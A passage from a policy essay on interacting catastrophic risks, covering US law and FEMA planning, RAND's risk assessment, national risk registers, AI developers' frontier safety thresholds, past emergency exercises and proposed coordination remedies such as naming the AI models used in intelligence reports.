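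Meanwhile, intelligence analysts would estimate the chance that someone released the disease on purpose. If they used an AI model, the people reading their report might not know, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship. The health agency might have asked the same model about the outbreak. The country's leader would then receive two reports that seemed to confirm each other. Only a coordinator who saw both reports and asked how each was produced would be likely to notice that they relied on the same model. The model's developer might know that both agencies were customers but probably couldn't see what they had asked.

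Laws on reporting AI incidents would not help much. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A mistaken intelligence estimate might not count as such an incident, and the military crisis could be over within 15 days.

The leader could call the other government and share the laboratory results, but no rule requires it. Sharing information also doesn't guarantee that it will reach the right people, as Norway found with its rocket launch in 1995.

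Some links between institutions already exist. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American health officials and FBI agents have trained to jointly investigate suspicious outbreaks. No comparably well-established practice exists for checking whether a health agency and an intelligence agency have relied on the same AI model.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the U.S. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which is meant to cover these dangers together. The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the health department and NASA. The U.S. Code lists six examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate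 change and emerging technologies.

The government had to report to Congress within a year and must do so again every ten years, so the next report is due in 2033. Ten years is far too long between reports on AI, though it may be suitable for supervolcanoes.

Each report must include an estimate of the total risk over the next 30 years, along with separate estimates for the most worrying threats. The Act doesn't mention interactions, although nobody can calculate the total without them. Suppose that six threats each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in that period. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

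1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

It would be only 5% if the six always happened together, and 30% if no two ever did.

Another part of the Act is much closer to planning for a joint catastrophe. It tells the government to add an annex on catastrophic incidents to its emergency plans. The U.S. Code lists what the planners must assume:

- Transport, communications, energy, health care and water systems may have failed.
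- State and local governments can barely function.
- The emergency has exceeded what normal disaster-relief laws can handle.
- The armed forces can't help much, for example because they are fighting a war.

Planners can prepare for living without electricity or telephones without knowing what will cause the loss. This is useful for AI risk, because the same plan works whether the cause is a cyberattack, a software fault or a war.

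FEMA must test the annex in an exercise within a year of its completion, and the homeland security secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so a delay in finishing it would also delay the exercise and the report. The Act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

The annex requirement was still law as of 22 September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, but FEMA has less capacity to carry it out. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in *FEMA Workforce* (August 2026) that staff cuts and a lack of planning might affect the agency's readiness. President Trump had earlier dismissed every member of the council that Congress created to advise FEMA's head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). A separate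 council Trump set up to review the agency approved its final recommendations in May 2026.

### What RAND's assessment covered

The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to carry out the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on each of six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It describes the likelihood and consequences of each, the quality of the evidence and how the risk might change over the next ten years.

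They chose not to focus on probabilities, and their figures are too uneven for a single total to mean much. A supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, and an asteroid large enough to devastate the world strikes about once every ten million years, but estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They found little data or rigorous modelling for AI.

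Willis and colleagues named interactions between risks as one of four main influences on the total risk, along with new technology, weak international governance and slow human development. But they discussed interactions in only about half a page and did not model them, so their assessment mostly lists the risks separately. They suggested, for example, that a pandemic or nuclear war could leave the world less able to deflect an asteroid, and that warming could spread disease to new regions. AI might make pandemics, nuclear war and climate change more likely or more severe, but it could also help people prevent them.

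The discussion touches on about nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six dangers. It leaves out the pair of nuclear war and climate change, for example, even though smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet. A fuller version could have described, for every pair, how one danger might affect the other and how strong the evidence was. A numerical model would not necessarily have been better than a written discussion, since the team would have had to invent most of its inputs.

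The assessment also offers little to officials who must respond to a disaster involving AI. Its table of protective measures lists ways to recover from each of the other five dangers, but the entry for AI is "not applicable" because how such a disaster would unfold is too uncertain. The annex avoids this problem by planning for a disaster's effects.

### Risk registers and international proposals

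A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers most serious. Britain publishes one of the most detailed, with nearly 90 risks in the 2025 edition. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, score its likelihood and impact from one to five, and place it on a grid. The grid helps ministers compare a flood with a cyberattack but can't show how one would affect the other. The written entries cover such effects better. For example, the entry on a nationwide power failure describes how losing electricity would disrupt telephones, water and fuel supplies.

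The public inquiry into Britain's response to COVID-19 found in 2024 that the country had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, when assessing risks, and had paid too little attention to connections between them. The inquiry also criticised the number and complexity of the bodies responsible for emergencies, so creating another might not have helped.

According to GAO, FEMA's National Risk Index combines a community's likely losses from natural hazards with its social conditions and ability to recover. That helps a county prepare for storms, but the index doesn't cover nuclear war or AI.

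The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) argues that governments can't deal with climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI in "isolated silos". One contributor, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that a cyber or space incident could cause unintended nuclear escalation. Yet the report devotes a separate chapter to each risk. It discusses AI mainly in military decisions and has no chapter on pandemics.

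In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a more practical arrangement, an "emergency platform". This would have been a set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies and others together during a crisis that affects many countries and sectors at once, not a permanent organisation. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments asked the secretary-general only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing authority. Under the Pact, armed conflict is not by itself a "complex global shock", its term for such crises, so a military crisis might not qualify until an outbreak or some other wide disruption had made it worse.

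Guterres has also called for international governance of AI. A global framework for managing AI risks could fill the largest gap in the table of responsibilities, but it could also become another single-risk institution unless its staff were required to work with WHO and the bodies that deal with nuclear weapons.

### Separate thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers also divide danger into categories. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The Federation of American Scientists points to three that were in use in May 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A developer generally chooses a few categories, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.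 It sets one or more thresholds in each, tests new models against them and adds safeguards when a model reaches one.

Separate thresholds make it clear what the staff must test, but they can miss a combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that some harm requires success at two tasks in different categories, and that a person without AI has an independent 20% chance at each. A new model raises each chance to 40%. If the developer adds safeguards only when a model triples someone's chance in one category, this model stays below both thresholds. But the chance of succeeding at both tasks has risen from

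20% × 20% = 4%

to

40% × 40% = 16%

which is a fourfold increase.

No well-known threshold covers a combination of categories. Testing every combination would be expensive, since four categories form 11 combinations of two or more. The Federation recommends building tests around specific threats, considering who could use a model, what they want and which obstacles really stop them. Such tests could cover several categories when a threat involves them, without covering every combination.

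Even a perfect test of a model would miss many joint failures, because these depend on where people use the model. A model could pass every test and still give the same wrong answer to a health agency and an intelligence agency. For high-risk uses, the Federation therefore recommends independent reviews, records of what the system did and backup procedures that staff have tested. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take steps towards openness about safety frameworks and serious incidents. The Federation sees these laws as ways to gather evidence, not as finished templates for a national law.

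### What exercises have found

The closest precedent for the outbreak during a military crisis is Dark Winter, an American exercise from June 2001 whose scenario didn't involve AI. Former senior officials and others played members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. They had met to discuss an Iraqi threat to Kuwait when they learned of smallpox cases in Oklahoma. The country had too little vaccine, state and federal officials disagreed about who could restrict travel, and the players couldn't work out who was behind the attack.

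By the end of the Dark Winter exercise, smallpox had spread to 25 states. But the designers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which critics considered much too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how fast smallpox would spread, but better evidence that officials could disagree about who was in charge.

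In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. Participants were unsure how the health department and FEMA should divide the work. Officials still hadn't resolved this confusion when COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and in March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA.

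FEMA also runs a National Level Exercise every two years, with thousands of participants. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes how the 2024 exercise combined a hurricane in Hawaii with cyberattacks in Guam, so existing agencies do practise for more than one danger at a time. The 2020 exercise was to focus on cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it because its staff were busy with COVID-19.

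The current exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, concerns cyberattacks on essential services with help from a terrorist organisation. Its published objectives don't mention AI. The health and energy departments also run large exercises, and no law requires them to coordinate these with FEMA's. The government doesn't publish the results of the National Level Exercises, so outsiders can't tell what failed or whether anyone fixed it.

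Practice for one danger may not prepare a government for another. The exercises that preceded the current series concentrated on terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The government had held such exercises before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, but a Senate committee judged it largely unprepared for the storm.

Most exercises about AI have focused on the race to develop it. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players lead governments and companies as AI advances. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings come from the organisers' observations, not from a controlled comparison. Few public exercises have had the officials who would handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis practise doing so while an AI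 system they relied on was failing.

A failure in a realistic exercise shows that something can go wrong, but success is weaker evidence that it won't. If officials handled ten varied exercises without a serious failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 5%

Officials who fail about a quarter of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through ten exercises without a failure. They might also perform better in an exercise than in a real emergency, because they know the exercise will end and nobody will die.

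### The case for looking across risks

The Federation of American Scientists held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026 and found that discussions of AI and global risk were often divided by subject. Nuclear experts concentrated on command systems, biosecurity experts on weapons design and dangerous information, and cybersecurity experts on automated attacks, and the three groups had no shared framework or vocabulary. The roundtables were mostly divided the same way, with five on particular subjects and only the last on how the subjects fit together.

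More than 300 people took part in the project, but their views don't amount to 300 independent findings. The Federation invited people with an interest in AI and security, and its partner and funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter control of AI. The organisers also weren't seeking consensus. The project is good evidence that many experts see the field as fragmented, but it didn't measure how often fragmentation causes failures.

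The invented example of the two warning sensors gives a stronger reason to examine risks together. AI cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, but half of the remaining ones appeared on both, so simultaneous false alarms would be 5,000 times as frequent as before. An official in charge of either sensor would report a great improvement, and only someone responsible for both would see the danger. The same problem could arise wherever separate offices adopt the same software.

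### The case for specialists

Specialist bodies can work well when their duties are clear. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth in 2032. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By 29 January 2025 astronomers put the chance of an impact at 1.3%, above the 1% level at which they must warn the UN. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs then notified every member state, and an advisory group from 20 space agencies began to consider responses. The estimate rose to 3.1% before further observations lowered it to 0.004% on 24 February.

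Romana Kofler, who works at the UN office, describes the asteroid case in the Global Challenges Foundation's report. The Foundation points out that no comparable system exists for a collapse of the main Atlantic ocean current. But asteroids are unusually easy to deal with, because astronomers in different countries can calculate the same number from the same observations, and there is no adversary who might hide or retaliate. An intelligence agency that announced a 1.3% chance of a biological attack would have much more trouble convincing a rival.

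Specialists can also notice what a general coordinator would miss. In New York, a veterinary pathologist saw that the birds didn't fit the diagnosis. She needed someone at the health agencies to listen to her, and a new department for combined animal and human disease might not have been any quicker.

Bodies with a broad remit are often weak. In 2022 Congress created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy across the government, but by the summer of 2025 it reportedly had no staff. Mergers can also be disruptive. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and after Katrina many critics argued that the department's focus on terrorism had weakened preparation for natural disasters.

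Reducing each risk separately also reduces many joint risks. The chance of both a war and a pandemic is

P(both) = P(pandemic) × P(war, given a pandemic)

Halving the chance of a pandemic also halves the chance of a pandemic that leads to war, as long as any pandemic that does occur is as likely to lead to war as before. Better vaccines would therefore reduce this joint risk even if health officials never considered nuclear weapons.

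This is a good argument when one danger triggers or worsens another, because preventing either one breaks the chain. It is much weaker when two systems have a common cause of failure, as the sensors do. It can also fail when a response to one danger weakens protection against another, as when a ministry funds its AI programme with money meant for pandemics. In the last two cases, someone has to look at both risks together, though that could be an official with a narrow, well-defined duty instead of a new institution.

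### Comparing the remedies

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a joint assessment mechanism under the UN secretary-general for outbreaks of unknown origin. It would deal with cases that don't clearly belong to either WHO, which handles disease, or the UN experts who investigate alleged attacks.

The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed proposals for AI. It wants the government to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, create a reserve of security-cleared AI experts for emergencies, and set up a national office for reporting AI incidents. It also wants governments to warn one another about dangerous AI behaviour through secret and open channels. The Federation cites Anthropic's work with the US nuclear security agency on safeguards for AI models as a successful example of cooperation across fields. It recommends exercises on AI-driven military escalation,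 AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, self-spreading cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. Each of these scenarios starts with AI, so the exercises would not necessarily test an outbreak and a military crisis together.

Willis and colleagues recommend a portfolio of measures that is tested against many possible futures and emphasises measures that help with several dangers. Suppose four dangers each cause 100 expected deaths. A specialised measure that cuts deaths from one danger by 30% saves 30 lives, while emergency supplies that cut deaths from all four by 10% save 40. The supplies would also help if two of the disasters happened together, though perhaps less if both used up the same stock.

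| Proposal | How it could help in the disputed outbreak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment mechanism | Scientists could start work before anyone decided whether there had been an attack | They would still need access to the site |
| UN emergency platform | Health and security officials could meet quickly | It would have no power over governments |
| Global AI framework | Countries could agree on rules for high-risk uses of AI | Negotiations may be slow and cover only AI |
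| AI incident reporting and expert reserve | Officials might learn that two reports came from the same model | Agencies may keep their errors secret |
| Measures that help with many dangers | Clinics, supplies and backup communications would be useful whatever the cause | They wouldn't settle the accusation |
| Coordinated exercises | Health and military officials would already know whom to call | The lessons may stay secret or go unused |

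The Global Challenges Foundation favours broader reform, including stronger international law and a larger role for poorer countries. It also highlights its partners' ideas for a Global Climate and Nature Council and a UN commissioner for future generations. These bodies might draw more political attention to neglected risks, but a council on climate and nature would still leave nuclear weapons, disease and AI to other institutions. Reform on this scale could also take decades.

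The narrower remedies seem more likely to help soon. Governments could require every intelligence report to name any AI model its authors used, and assign one official to check whether supposedly independent warnings came from the same model. Neither measure needs a treaty or a new agency. The check would be hardest for classified systems, because the official would need records that agencies rarely share.
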